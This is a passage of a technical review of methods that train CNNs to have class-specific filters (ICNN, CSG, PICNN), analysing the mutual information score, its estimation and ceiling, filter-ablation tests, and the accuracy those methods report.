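The activation $h_k$ in this definition is the filter's map averaged over all positions. On the 3×3 map from the template example, a cat's head that gives 18 in one position and zero elsewhere produces an activation of 2, and so does a response of 2 in all nine positions. If cats always produced the first map and ships the second, the averages would be identical even though the maps are clearly different. The MIS therefore can't distinguish ICNN's single sharp peak from a diffuse response to the background.

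Averaging also makes a filter's activation depend on the size of the object in the image. A cat that fills the frame and produces 18 in all nine positions has nine times the average activation of the small cat. A filter that responds more to cats than to dogs of the same size can therefore respond more to a large dog than to a small cat, and this overlap between the classes lowers its score.

How much this matters depends on the network. In a ResNet, the final linear layer receives only the averages, so the score at least looks at the same numbers as the classifier. AlexNet was built with fully connected layers that read the map position by position, so its classifier can use class information that the score misses. (Guo and colleagues write their version of the formula with the whole map and do not mention pooling, but they cite Liang and colleagues for the score and presumably calculate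 it the same way.)

### Estimating the score from neighbouring images

Liang and colleagues estimated each entry of the matrix with *mutual_info_classif*, a function in the Python library scikit-learn. It calculates the estimate from distances between activations, using three neighbours by default. The method for pairing a continuous variable with a categorical one comes from *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets* (Ross, 2014). Ross wanted to know how strongly each base in a DNA strand affects the electric current through a tiny pore.

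For the question "is it a cat?", the procedure takes one image at a time. If image $i$ shows a cat, it finds the $k$-th closest activation among the other cats, where $k$ is usually 3. It then counts the images of any class within that distance and calls the count $m_i$. If the image does not show a cat, the search runs among the other non-cats. The image's contribution is

$$I_i = \psi(N) - \psi(N_i) + \psi(k) - \psi(m_i)$$

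where $N$ is the number of images, $N_i$ is the number with the same answer as image $i$, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The average of all the contributions is the estimate, in nats.

With 1,000 images and 100 cats, the first two terms come to 2.31 for a cat and 0.105 for any other image. If the filter fires only for cats, a cat's three nearest cats are also its three nearest images, so $m_i$ is 3 and the last two terms cancel. The estimate is then $0.1 \times 2.31 + 0.9 \times 0.105 = 0.326$, very close to the true value of 0.325. If the third-nearest cat is only the sixth-nearest image, the cat's contribution falls by 0.78. If cats are no more common around the image than anywhere else, $m_i$ is about 30 and the cat's contribution is close to zero.

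The method assumes that no two activations are exactly equal, which is false for filters that output zero for many images. It would fail badly for a strictly on-off version of the cat-dog-ship filter, which gives 300 images the same activation. A cat would be at distance zero from 299 other images, including its third-nearest cat, and would contribute $-2.47$ instead of about 1.20. The function therefore adds a little random noise to separate repeated values, according to the copy of its source code that NetApp (2021) hosts.

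Multiplying all of a filter's activations by ten doesn't change which ones are nearest neighbours, so the estimate stays the same. A filter therefore can't raise its MIS just by responding more strongly, though it can improve ICNN's loss that way.

### What sample size does to the estimate

Ross tested the method on artificial data with known mutual information, in sets of 400 and 10,000 points. It consistently gave good results with a small $k$. The older approach of sorting values into bins depended heavily on bin size. With 10,000 points, the best size was about 100 points per bin for one distribution and about 600 for another. Very small bins are particularly risky for scoring filters. With one image per bin, every bin contains only one answer, so the estimate equals the entropy of the yes-or-no answer, and even a filter that responds at random would look like a perfect detector.

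Choosing the number of neighbours, $k$, involves a milder version of this trade-off. A larger $k$ makes the estimate steadier but blurs it, because the method treats the density of activations as constant out to the $k$-th neighbour. That distance depends on the number of images in the class. Three neighbours are 0.3% of a class in the CIFAR-10 test set, which has 1,000 images per class, but 3% in the CIFAR-100 test set, which has 100.

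Taking the maximum over classes also biases the score upward. If a filter's activation is unrelated to every class, its true mutual information with each class is zero, but the estimates vary slightly and the MIS is the highest of them. With more classes, a high estimate is more likely to occur by chance. Shuffling the labels and recalculating the score shows how much of the original score comes from noise.

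The score also depends on which images are sampled. Guo and colleagues calculated all their scores on test images. Liang and colleagues say they sampled "across the dataset", which doesn't specify how many images they used or whether the network had trained on them. A network usually separates its training images more cleanly than new ones, so training images would probably give higher scores.

### The published scores

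On CIFAR-10, CSG raised the MIS of a ResNet-20 from 0.1119 under standard training to 0.1603. With CSG on ImageNet, the MIS of a ResNet-18 rose from 0.5514 to 0.6259. Liang and colleagues also found a higher score with CSG on their third task, classifying six kinds of animals in PASCAL VOC photographs.

Guo and colleagues compared PICNN with standard training on nine CNNs and one transformer, ViT-b-12, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. STL-10 is another benchmark with ten classes. Each cell gives the MIS for standard training first, then PICNN.

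| Network | CIFAR-10 | Six animals | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.191 / 0.243 | 0.203 / 0.246 | 0.148 / 0.224 |
| VGG-11 | 0.128 / 0.177 | 0.138 / 0.166 | 0.142 / 0.131 |
| AlexNet | 0.091 / 0.191 | 0.122 / 0.169 | 0.115 / 0.118 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.163 / 0.257 | 0.148 / 0.229 | 0.200 / 0.266 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.208 / 0.261 | 0.176 / 0.251 | 0.210 / 0.258 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.174 / 0.253 | 0.165 / 0.253 | 0.229 / 0.275 |
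| ResNet-50 | 0.115 / 0.231 | | |
| ResNet-152 | 0.150 / 0.230 | | |
| Wide-ResNet | 0.117 / 0.204 | | |
| ViT-b-12 | 0.066 / 0.096 | | |

PICNN scored higher in 21 of these 22 comparisons. The exception is VGG-11 on STL-10. Guo and colleagues overlook it when they describe DenseNet-121 on the animals as the only case where PICNN wasn't best on every interpretability measure. The table has one figure per setting and no measure of spread, so a gain as small as AlexNet's on STL-10 (0.115 to 0.118) may well be chance, but the overall pattern is too consistent to be explained by chance.

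The choice of network affects the score about as much as the training method does. Networks given standard training on CIFAR-10 score from 0.066 to 0.208. A ResNet-18 with standard training scores 0.191 in this table, higher than the 0.160 of the ResNet-20 that Liang and colleagues trained with CSG. These two scores don't show which training method is better, because the networks also differ in size, in the number of filters in the scored layer (128 against 64) and in whether they started from ImageNet weights. The MIS is useful for comparing training methods only when everything else is the same.

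Guo and colleagues made such a comparison for CSG and for ICCNN, which trains groups of filters to respond to the same image region. All four versions of the network are ResNet-18s.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | Six animals | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.191 | 0.203 | 0.148 |
| ICCNN | 0.067 | 0.140 | 0.052 |
| CSG | 0.132 | 0.148 | 0.115 |
| PICNN | 0.243 | 0.246 | 0.224 |

ICCNN's low scores are expected because its grouping loss doesn't use class labels. CSG's are harder to explain because they are lower than with standard training, whereas Liang and colleagues found that CSG raised the score. The rerun network was also much less accurate than its baseline on CIFAR-10, possibly because of a training problem, but the gap wasn't as large on the other two datasets. Starting from ImageNet weights alone can't explain the reversal either, because Liang and colleagues did the same with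 their animal images and still saw a gain. CSG's effect on the MIS will remain in dispute until a third group repeats the experiment.

### The ceiling

A score of 0.243 sounds low if one imagines a scale from 0 to 1. But the highest possible MIS depends on the number of classes. A filter can't reveal more about a yes-or-no question than the entropy of the answer, and as Ross notes, it reaches that limit only if its activations for the two answers do not overlap at all. With $C$ equally frequent classes, every entry of the matrix has the same limit, and so does the average:

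$$\mathrm{MIS} \le H(Y_c) = -\frac{1}{C}\ln\frac{1}{C} - \left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)\ln\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)$$

For large $C$ this is close to $(1+\ln C)/C$, so it shrinks quickly. It is 0.325 nats for 10 classes, 0.056 for 100, 0.031 for 200 and 0.008 for 1,000.

Neither paper gives this limit, so the percentages below were calculated for this report from the ResNet-18 scores that Guo and colleagues published. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

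| Dataset | Ceiling | Standard training | PICNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.325 | 0.191 (59%) | 0.243 (75%) |
| STL-10 | 0.325 | 0.148 (46%) | 0.224 (69%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.056 | 0.020 (36%) | 0.026 (46%) |
| TinyImageNet | 0.031 | 0.010 (32%) | 0.017 (54%) |

PICNN's raw score falls by almost 90% from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, mostly because the maximum possible score is lower on CIFAR-100. As a share of each dataset's maximum, the score falls from 75% to 46%. On the same scale, Liang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks reached 34% with standard training and 49% with CSG.

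The six animals are left out because their classes differ in size. With unequal classes, the ceiling is the highest entropy among the yes-or-no questions, usually the question about the most common class. For six classes, the ceiling is 0.451 nats if they are equal in size and higher if one is moderately more common than the rest, so PICNN's 0.246 would be at most about 55% of it. A network could also raise its MIS here by assigning more filters to the most common animal.

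Percentages still aren't fully comparable between datasets. An on-off filter that fires for exactly two classes reaches 57% of the ceiling with ten classes and 75% with 100, because two classes are a much smaller share of the larger dataset. It may be more intuitive to convert a score into the number of classes an on-off filter with that score would fire for. With ten classes, the score is 0.325 for one class, 0.186 for two, 0.134 for three and 0.100 for four. The average filter in the standard ResNet-18 is therefore about as informative as a filter for two classes, and PICNN's falls between one and two. In Liang and colleagues' ResNet-20, CSG moved the average from between three and four classes to between two and three. On CIFAR-100, the equivalent is about 14 classes for standard training and 8 for PICNN.

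This conversion shouldn't be taken literally, because a filter can also lose information by missing images of its own class. A filter that fires for half of all cats and for nothing else scores 0.129, slightly less than the cat-dog-ship filter. It might detect cats' faces and miss the cats that look away. A person would probably find this filter much easier to name than the cat-dog-ship filter, but the MIS doesn't distinguish low scores caused by extra classes from those caused by missed images.

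### Scores above the ceiling

CSG's published ImageNet scores can't match the score's definition because they are too high. With 1,000 equally frequent classes, the maximum possible score is 0.0079 nats, or 0.0114 bits. The published scores are 0.5514 and 0.6259, about 70 and 79 times the maximum in nats.

Sampling error doesn't explain the average of 0.6259 either. In Ross's formula, $m_i$ is never smaller than $k$, so the last two terms together can't raise an image's contribution. So on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, with 50 per class, the estimate can't exceed 0.0079 for any filter and class. For the average to reach 0.6259, at least one class would have to make up about a third of the sample.

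Liang and colleagues don't explain in their appendix how they calculated the scores. They may have used the whole label on ImageNet instead of one class at a time, which would raise the ceiling to 6.9 nats. They may instead have used a continuous class score, in which case the ceiling wouldn't apply. Their formula uses the true label, but they describe the score as the information between a filter's activation and the "prediction on each class". A misplaced decimal point is less likely, because dividing both scores by 100 would put them at 70% and 79% of the ceiling. That is far above the same group's CIFAR-10 results, even though there were only 512 filters for 1,000 classes.

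Whatever the reason, the ImageNet pair is not evidence about one-versus-rest information. The CIFAR-10 scores and all of Guo and colleagues' scores, including those for 100 and 200 classes, are within their limits.

### Entangled filters with perfect scores

Ross recommends mutual information because it detects any kind of relationship between two variables. This is a drawback when looking for class-specific filters, as the inverted and graded filters in the four-class example showed. The inverted filter fires for everything except ships, and the graded filter has a separate level for every class. With ten classes, both score 0.325, the same as a filter that fires only for ships.

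The direction of the response distinguishes the inverted filter from the true one. It can be checked using the mean activation for each class, which Liang and colleagues' appendix uses for another purpose. One could take the maximum only over classes for which the filter fires more than it does for the rest. With this restriction, the true ship filter keeps its score of 0.325, while the inverted filter drops to 0.011, its highest score for any of the nine classes that activate it.

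Checking the direction doesn't rule out the graded filter, because the class with the highest level passes that test. The rest of the filter's row in the matrix, which the MIS ignores, distinguishes it from a true ship filter. A true ship filter has one entry of 0.325 and nine of 0.011, so the gap between its highest and second-highest entries is 0.314. The graded filter has ten entries of 0.325, so its gap is zero.

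Class selectivity, the index that some researchers have added to the training loss, catches both cases. With $\mu_{\max}$ for the mean activation on the filter's strongest class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ for the mean on all the others, it is

$$s = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

| Filter, with ten equally frequent classes | Highest information | Gap to second-highest | Class selectivity |
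|---|---|---|---|
| fires only for ships | 0.325 | 0.314 | 1 |
| fires for everything except ships | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.06 |
| has a separate level for every class | 0.325 | 0 | 0.33 |
| fires for cats, dogs and ships | 0.134 | 0 | 0.64 |
| fires for half of the cats | 0.129 | 0.124 | 1 |

Selectivity can't replace the MIS, because it uses only averages. A filter that fires for one cat in a thousand and for nothing else gets the maximum selectivity of 1, even though it misses the other 999 cats. Reporting both scores would take almost no extra work, since they come from the same activations.

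Some evidence suggests that these cases aren't common in practice, at least for CSG. Liang and colleagues plotted the whole information matrix for CIFAR-10, and it looks sparser with the gates than under standard training. Graded filters would have filled entire rows. The largest entries in the matrix also almost coincide with the open gates. An inverted filter that doesn't activate for ships has nothing to pass through a ship gate, so many such filters would have made the match worse. Both observations come from inspecting plots of one network, and Guo and colleagues publish only the scores.

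Ablation, or setting a filter to zero, is another way to tell such filters apart. Ablating a true ship filter changes the network's output only for ships. Ablating the inverted filter changes it for every class except ships, and ablating the graded filter changes it for all ten classes.

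## Removing filters and reading the confusion matrix

Ablation also tests whether the network needs a filter to recognise a class, which scores based on activations cannot do. A filter can carry plenty of information about a class without being needed. If two filters fire only for ships and always give the same output, each has the maximum information about ships, yet the network could do without either one if its classifier gave the other more weight. A filter can also be needed even though it carries no label information by itself, as in the earlier example of two on-off neurons that identify the class only as a pair.

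### A class without its filters

A confusion matrix shows which classes a network mixes up. It has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and each entry counts the images with that combination. Correct predictions lie on the diagonal. In this invented example with 100 images per class, someone removes the plane filters.

| True class | Predicted plane / ship / cat, all filters | Predicted plane / ship / cat, no plane filters |
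|---|---|---|
| plane | 92 / 6 / 2 | 0 / 71 / 29 |
| ship | 5 / 93 / 2 | 0 / 97 / 3 |
| cat | 1 / 2 / 97 | 0 / 2 / 98 |

If the filters are class-specific, removing the plane filters eliminates the correct predictions in the plane row and leaves the other rows about as accurate. Those rows may improve slightly, because the network can no longer misclassify ships as planes. If the filters were perfectly class-specific, planes would activate none of the remaining ones, so every plane image would get the same scores, the linear layer's constants $b_c$, and be assigned to the same wrong class. In practice, planes still activate the remaining filters somewhat, so most are assigned to similar classes such as ships.

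The rows that stay the same matter as much as the row that gets worse. If the removed filters also responded to ships, the ship row would get worse too. If every row gets worse, the network may just be fragile.

Overall accuracy falls from 94% to 65% here, but it hides this pattern when there are many classes. Misclassifying every example of one class lowers accuracy by at most 10 percentage points with ten equally frequent classes, and by at most 0.1 points with 1,000.

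### Removing the plane filters from a CSG network

Liang and colleagues ran this test on ResNet-20s trained on CIFAR-10, which have 64 filters in the last convolutional layer. They removed every filter in the CSG network whose gate for "plane" was above 0.5, and the 10% of filters in the standard network with the highest average activation for planes. The CSG network then failed to recognise planes, while the standard network still recognised them. The same happened when they removed the filters for two classes at once. They conclude that the filters for a class are necessary for recognising it, because the remaining filters mainly respond to other classes and can't replace the ones removed.

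The training doesn't guarantee this result. The gated path trains the plane filters to be sufficient for recognising planes, but no term in the loss stops the rest of the layer from recognising planes as well.

The two removals were probably similar in size. Ten percent of 64 filters is about six, and a class in these CSG networks typically had about six filters of its own. If the threshold also included filters shared between classes, the CSG network may have lost up to ten.

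Choosing the filters by their average activation is a bigger problem. Suppose one filter in the standard network has an average activation of 5 for every class, and another has 3 for planes and 0 for everything else. Ranking by activation for planes removes the first and keeps the second, which is the one that distinguishes planes. The ranking also ignores the classifier's weights, so it can select a filter that contributes nothing to the plane score. The standard network may have continued to recognise planes because its best plane filters were not removed.

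A fairer test would remove filters from both networks by the same rule, for instance in order of their information about planes, and report how many must be removed before recognition fails. It would also remove six random filters from the CSG network as a control. Liang and colleagues plot the confusion matrices and describe only what happens to the classes that lost their filters.

### Keeping or removing a whole cluster

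Guo and colleagues summarized the test with two numbers. ACC2 is the accuracy when the classifier receives only the filters in a class's own cluster, which tests whether the cluster is sufficient. ACC3 is the accuracy when the classifier receives all the other filters, which tests whether the cluster is necessary. Ideally, ACC2 would match the full network's accuracy and ACC3 would be close to zero. The table gives ACC2 first, then ACC3, for ResNet-18s.

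| Dataset | Standard training | CSG, rerun by Guo and colleagues | PICNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.588 / 0.950 | 0.505 / 0.659 | 0.948 / 0.333 |
| Six animals | 0.769 / 0.781 | 0.686 / 0.666 | 0.798 / 0.639 |
| STL-10 | 0.778 / 0.894 | 0.373 / 0.699 | 0.893 / 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.039 / 0.753 | | 0.707 / 0.131 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.010 / 0.619 | | 0.514 / 0.082 |

On CIFAR-10, PICNN's clusters are almost sufficient by themselves, and the network loses about two thirds of its correct predictions when they are removed. ACC3 fell steadily as Guo and colleagues raised the weight of the interpretation pathway from 0 to 10, so the network depends more on the clusters when this training is stronger.

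The clusters are much less necessary on the other two small datasets. On the animals, the network still classifies 64% of images correctly without the right cluster, compared with 80% with all its filters. The result is more extreme for EfficientNet-B0, which has an ACC2 of 0.937 and an ACC3 of 0.873 on the same images. Evidently, the filters outside the cluster can also classify most animals.

Standard training is a weak baseline here because a standard network has no clusters. Guo and colleagues assigned it random ones by filling the correspondence matrix with random values and sampling from it. If a random cluster held half the filters, the network should be about equally accurate using either half alone. The gap between 0.588 and 0.950 on CIFAR-10 therefore suggests that the random clusters were much smaller than half the layer. Removing a few random filters from a large layer usually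 does little harm, so an ACC3 of 0.950 is almost no evidence about entanglement. The procedure also doesn't keep the random clusters the same size as the learned ones.

The baseline can also vary by chance. In a standard DenseNet-121 trained on the animals, the random clusters reached an accuracy of 0.917 by themselves. Removing them lowered accuracy to 0.714, whereas removing PICNN's learned clusters lowered it only to 0.763. Guo and colleagues suggest that DenseNet's many connections make its filters hard to group, but the unusual figures come from the standard network, whose clusters were random. A stronger baseline would pick the most informative filters for each class from the standard network, in the same numbers as PICNN's clusters. Liang and colleagues' ranking by activation is flawed, but unlike random selection, it is meant to find filters related to the class.

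Guo and colleagues' rerun of CSG conflicts with Liang and colleagues' original test. With the filters for the right class removed, the rerun network still classified 66% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the original network failed on planes. Planes may not be a typical class, or the rerun may have gone badly, as its low accuracy with all filters in place suggests.

ACC2 and ACC3 measure how the classifier depends on a cluster, but they can't show whether the cluster's filters stay inactive for other classes. In the earlier example of mixed filters, $g_1$ belongs to cats and $g_2$ to dogs, but each also responds half as strongly to the other class. With only $g_1$, the classifier recognises cats. Without $g_1$, a cat scores $-1/3$ for cat and $2/3$ for dog, so the classifier predicts a dog. The same holds for dogs and $g_2$, so ACC2 is perfect and ACC3 is zero even though the filters are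 mixed. Class selectivity would reveal the mixture, since each filter scores only 0.33.

ACC3 also covers only part of the confusion matrix. It measures accuracy on each class only when that class's own cluster is removed, so it includes planes without the plane cluster but not ships without the plane cluster. A network would therefore get an excellent ACC3 even if removing any cluster ruined accuracy on every class.

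Removing filters does, however, provide information that the mutual information score (MIS) does not. Guo and colleagues' two sampling methods gave almost the same MIS but very different values of ACC3, so filters with similar MIS can differ greatly in how much the network's accuracy depends on them.

### Removing units from ordinary networks

Experiments on ordinary networks seem to contradict the idea that class-specific filters are indispensable. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed units one at a time from a fully connected network trained on MNIST, an 11-layer CNN trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In the CNNs, they treated each filter's activation map as a unit and set the whole map to zero. They then compared the resulting increase in test loss with the unit's class selectivity.

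Morcos and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.095 on MNIST between a unit's selectivity and the harm done by removing it, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was $-0.428$, so removing selective filters tended to do less harm than removing unselective ones. On ImageNet, selective filters were no more important than others. The results were similar when they used mutual information instead of selectivity.

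They also removed more and more units in random order. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks with the same architecture trained on CIFAR-10, the five that generalised best were more robust to removal than the five that generalised worst. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations during training, also made networks more robust. It lowered the class selectivity of single filters but raised their label information, as one would expect if filters came to serve several classes.

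In ordinary training, heavy dependence on single units is a bad sign. But CSG and PICNN deliberately create dependence on particular filters, and a correlation among ordinary networks doesn't show that this deliberate dependence is harmful.

The results conflict partly because the experiments measure different things. Morcos and colleagues measured the loss over all classes, which dilutes damage to any one class. Amjad and colleagues cite an AlexNet experiment in which Zhou and colleagues measured classes individually. Removing the ten units in the fifth convolutional layer that were most informative about a class cut the network's detection of that class by more than 40% on average, though removing units had little effect on overall accuracy.

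### Comparing units within a layer

Amjad and colleagues found another reason for the weak correlations. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, ranked the neurons by label information or KL selectivity, and removed more and more from either end of the ranking. They removed many neurons because large networks contain so many duplicates that losing one often makes no difference. They averaged each result over 35 or 50 networks.

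When all the neurons of an MNIST network were ranked together, removing those with the least label information did more harm than removing neurons at random, so the more informative neurons seemed less important. When each layer was ranked separately, the result reversed, and removing the most informative neurons generally did the most harm.

The reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or changes direction when the groups are combined. Neurons in the first layer detect general features, so each carries little information about the class, but the second layer can't work without them. Neurons in the second layer are individually informative, but many are redundant. Ranking the two layers together therefore removes neurons from the first layer before those in the second. Amjad and colleagues conclude that scores for individual neurons should not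 be compared across layers.

This only partly explains Morcos and colleagues' result. The pattern within layers was clear for networks that set negative activations to zero, but weak for those with batch normalisation, which their CNNs used. Selectivity was also an unreliable guide in one layer of the Fashion-MNIST networks, where removing the least selective neurons did more harm than removing random ones.

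In the CIFAR-10 networks, a set of neurons could be sufficient for classification without being necessary. In the last hidden layer, 100 of the 500 neurons were enough for full accuracy, but Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the highest-ranked ones before the network could no longer classify at all. In the layer before it, about 70 of the 250 neurons were active. These were both sufficient and necessary, since removing them disabled the network and removing all the others had a negligible effect.

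*Uncovering Neural Learning Dynamics Through Latent Mutual Information* (Issitt, Merino and colleagues, 2026) supports the view that informative filters matter. The researchers trained VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on Imagenette2, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They estimated how much information each filter carried about the class label by sorting its average activation into 20 bins. In deeper layers, a minority of filters held a larger share of this information than in untrained networks.

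They removed the most informative filters of a layer until 30%, 50% or 70% of its summed information was gone, and compared this with removing the same number of random or least informative filters. Removing the most informative filters consistently reduced accuracy the most. To check that weaker signals alone didn't explain the drop, they scaled up the remaining activations to restore the layer's original strength and repeated the test, with similar results.

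Their test for single classes is close to the one on CSG, but it uses ordinary networks and better controls. For each class, they removed the VGG-16 filters most informative about it.

| Share of the class's information removed | Filters removed | Drop in the class's accuracy | Drop with random filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 to 8 | 1.5 to 2% | 0.1 to 0.3% |
| 10% | 14 to 16 | about twice as large | minimal |
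| 30% | | 7 to 19% for the most dependent classes | 0.5 to 1% |

An ordinary network thus already has filters that matter more to one class than random filters do. But the class survives their loss, whereas the CSG network stopped recognising planes after losing perhaps six to ten filters. (Those were a much larger share of a 64-filter layer than the same number would be in most layers of VGG-16.)

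Two of Issitt and colleagues' conclusions go further than this evidence. They write that removing filters leaves other classes unaffected, but they evaluated only the predictions for the targeted class, so the other rows of the confusion matrix are missing. They also write that a small subset of filters carries "nearly all" of the dependence on labels. But if 15 filters hold 10% of a class's information, and the rest are each less informative, well over 100 filters must share the total.

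Amjad and colleagues found more redundancy in deeper layers, while Issitt and colleagues found that features overlap in early layers and become specialised and hard to replace in later ones. The difference may come from the type of network, since only Issitt and colleagues studied CNNs.

Issitt and colleagues also tried to strengthen the dependence on labels by adding HSIC, the dependence measure described earlier, to the training loss of every convolutional layer. The accuracy of VGG-16 rose from 79.4% to 86.4%. The gain is surprisingly large given that the two weights they chose multiply the measure by 0.00001. They describe the term as a reward for dependence on labels, but their formula adds it to a loss that training minimises, which would discourage that dependence.

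### Whether other filters can fill in

Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, measured redundancy directly. They separate a filter's task information from its replaceability, meaning how well the other filters in the same layer can supply its output. The task information here concerns the margin by which the correct class's score exceeds the highest other score. Safaai and colleagues estimate it from the correlation $\rho$ between this margin and the filter's average activation:

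$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\rho^2)$$

This measure puts one-class filters at a disadvantage. With 100 classes, such a filter is inactive for 99% of images and can provide little information about their margins. But Safaai and colleagues still found the two properties largely separate when they repeated the comparison with one-versus-rest labels.

They removed 2,720 filters, one at a time, from ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2 networks trained on CIFAR-100, without retraining. Where the loss rose by more than 0.001, they replaced the missing activations with the best linear combination of eight other filters from the layer. This helped in 84.3% of cases and undid a median of 68.7% of the damage. Recovery correlated more strongly with how well the eight filters could reconstruct the missing one (rank correlation 0.423) than with task information (0.225). Among filters with similar task information,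 the correlation between recovery and reconstruction was still 0.218. These correlations are modest, so neither property comes close to determining what happens when a filter is removed.

The recovery shows that much of the damage from setting a filter to zero can come from later weights that were trained to use its output, even though the same information is available elsewhere in the layer. The tests on CSG and PICNN don't rule this out, because Liang and colleagues and Guo and colleagues kept the classifier fixed when they removed filters. A stricter test would retrain the linear layer on the remaining filters. If that layer still couldn't recognise planes without the plane filters, the information about planes would be confined to those filters.

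Safaai and colleagues also tested pruning, which permanently removes many filters to reduce the computation a network needs. They measured how much accuracy the networks kept over a range of sizes. Some scores for choosing which filters to keep were based on a filter's local role, meaning how strongly it responds to its input and how much it overlaps with its neighbours. Others were based on task information. The best local score beat the best task-information score by 8.0 percentage points on ResNet-18, 6.6 on VGG-16 and 10.1 on MobileNetV2. On VGG-16, keeping the filters with the largest weights worked even better.

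This appears to conflict with Issitt and colleagues' finding that the most informative filters are the necessary ones. The number of filters removed explains some of the conflict, since removing a single filter leaves its near-duplicates in place, while removing the filters that hold up to 70% of a layer's information leaves few substitutes. But pruning also removes many filters, so this can't be the whole explanation. Safaai and colleagues' pruning also applies one threshold to the whole network, which means comparing filters from different layers, something Amjad and colleagues advise against. They acknowledge that how pruning is divided among layers affects the rankings. The two studies also use different measures of information and different numbers of classes (10 and 100). Testing both measures on the same networks, one layer at a time, would show which of these differences matters.

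All these experiments remove filters from networks that have already been trained. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out that removing a single unit can reveal only what happens in a network that was trained with the unit present. Whether a network needs to learn class-specific units at all is a separate question, and answering it requires changing the units' selectivity during training and measuring the effect on accuracy.

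## What the training does to accuracy

The published results for ICNN, CSG and PICNN suggest that class-specific filters keep accuracy about level or raise it when a network has to distinguish six to 30 classes. Accuracy falls when ICNN has to separate one animal from random images, and when CSG or PICNN has to distinguish 100 or more classes.

The table compares the accuracy of each method, in percent, with that of the same network under standard training. Baselines for the same task differ between papers, so only the two accuracies within a row are comparable.

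| Method | Task | Network | Standard training | With the method | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNN | one animal or not (VOC) | VGG-16 | 98.66 | 95.39 | −3.27 |
| ICNN | one animal or not (VOC) | AlexNet | 95.40 | 93.93 | −1.47 |
| ICNN | six animals, softmax | VGG-16 | 89.71 | 91.60 | +1.89 |
| ICNN | six animals, softmax | VGG-S | 78.15 | 86.13 | +7.98 |
| ICNN | 30 animals, logistic | VGG-M | 96.73 | 97.99 | +1.26 |
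| CSG | six animals | ResNet-152 | 84.47 | 85.18 | +0.71 |
| CSG | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 91.69 | 91.92 | +0.23 |
| CSG | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | ResNet-18 | 69.76 | 67.84 | −1.92 |
| PICNN | six animals | ResNet-18 | 78.2 | 80.0 | +1.8 |
| PICNN | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.2 | 95.1 | −0.1 |
| PICNN | STL-10 | ResNet-18 | 89.5 | 89.6 | +0.1 |
| PICNN | CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 75.5 | 72.4 | −3.1 |
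| PICNN | TinyImageNet, 200 classes | ResNet-18 | 61.9 | 55.5 | −6.4 |
| CSG, rerun by Guo and colleagues | six animals | ResNet-18 | 78.2 | 78.1 | −0.1 |
| CSG, rerun by Guo and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.2 | 83.0 | −12.2 |
| CSG, rerun by Guo and colleagues | STL-10 | ResNet-18 | 89.5 | 88.8 | −0.7 |

### ICNN with one animal and with several

The ICNN rows are selected from 20 comparisons in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*. In the tasks with one animal, accuracy fell in all 12 comparisons, by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points. Baseline accuracy was high, so even a small drop could be a large relative increase in errors. For VGG-16 on VOC, the error rate more than tripled, from 1.3% to 4.6%. In the tasks with six or 30 animals, accuracy rose in all eight comparisons, by 0.5 to 8.0 points.

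Some of these gains are over very weak baselines. With the logistic loss, the network makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each animal, and accuracy is the share of these predictions that are correct. With 30 animals, a network that always predicted "no" would score 96.67%, because it would be right about 29 of the 30 for every image. The ordinary VGG-M scored 96.73% and the ordinary VGG-S 96.98%, which is hardly better. ICNN raised these scores to 97.99% and 98.72%, a real improvement, but over networks that had learned little by this measure. The softmax results for six animals show a similar pattern, with the largest gain for the weakest baseline (VGG-S) and the smallest for the strongest (VGG-16).

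The paper suggests that accuracy rises when the network classifies several kinds of animal because filters that acquire a clear meaning in early epochs make later learning easier, but it doesn't test this. Another possible cause is the extra convolutional layer ICNN adds near the top of the network. Zhang and colleagues later trained ordinary networks with an extra layer and measured how stable their filters' locations were, but didn't report those networks' accuracy.

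One comparison in the paper separates the effect of the mask from that of the mutual-information loss. In a task with one animal, networks with ICNN's mask but without its mutual-information loss were less accurate than ordinary networks, reaching 93.98% (AlexNet), 93.13% (VGG-M), 93.83% (VGG-S) and 97.02% (VGG-16). Adding the loss made VGG-M and VGG-S more accurate and VGG-16 less accurate. The loss therefore can't be responsible for the whole drop in accuracy. The mask is a plausible contributor, since it discards everything outside a small area around each filter's peak.

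The training made single filters more accurate but the full network less accurate. Zhang and colleagues tested each filter's ability to separate birds from random images by checking whether its highest activation exceeded a threshold, which they set to give the best accuracy. Average accuracy rose from 68.7% to 75.1% for filters in AlexNet, from 69.9% to 80.2% in VGG-M and from 72.1% to 82.4% in VGG-16. The full VGG-16, which can combine all its filters, fell from 98.91% to 96.51% on the same kind of task.

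Both ICNN papers warn in their introductions that the method may reduce accuracy a little, and their abstracts make no claim about accuracy.

### What the CSG and PICNN papers claim

Liang and colleagues write that CSG produces class-specific filters "without sacrifice on classification accuracy". That is fair for their two small tasks, where CSG got 23 more of the 10,000 test images right on CIFAR-10 and 12 more of 1,700 on the six animals. On ImageNet, however, CSG lost almost two percentage points, or about 960 of the 50,000 validation images.

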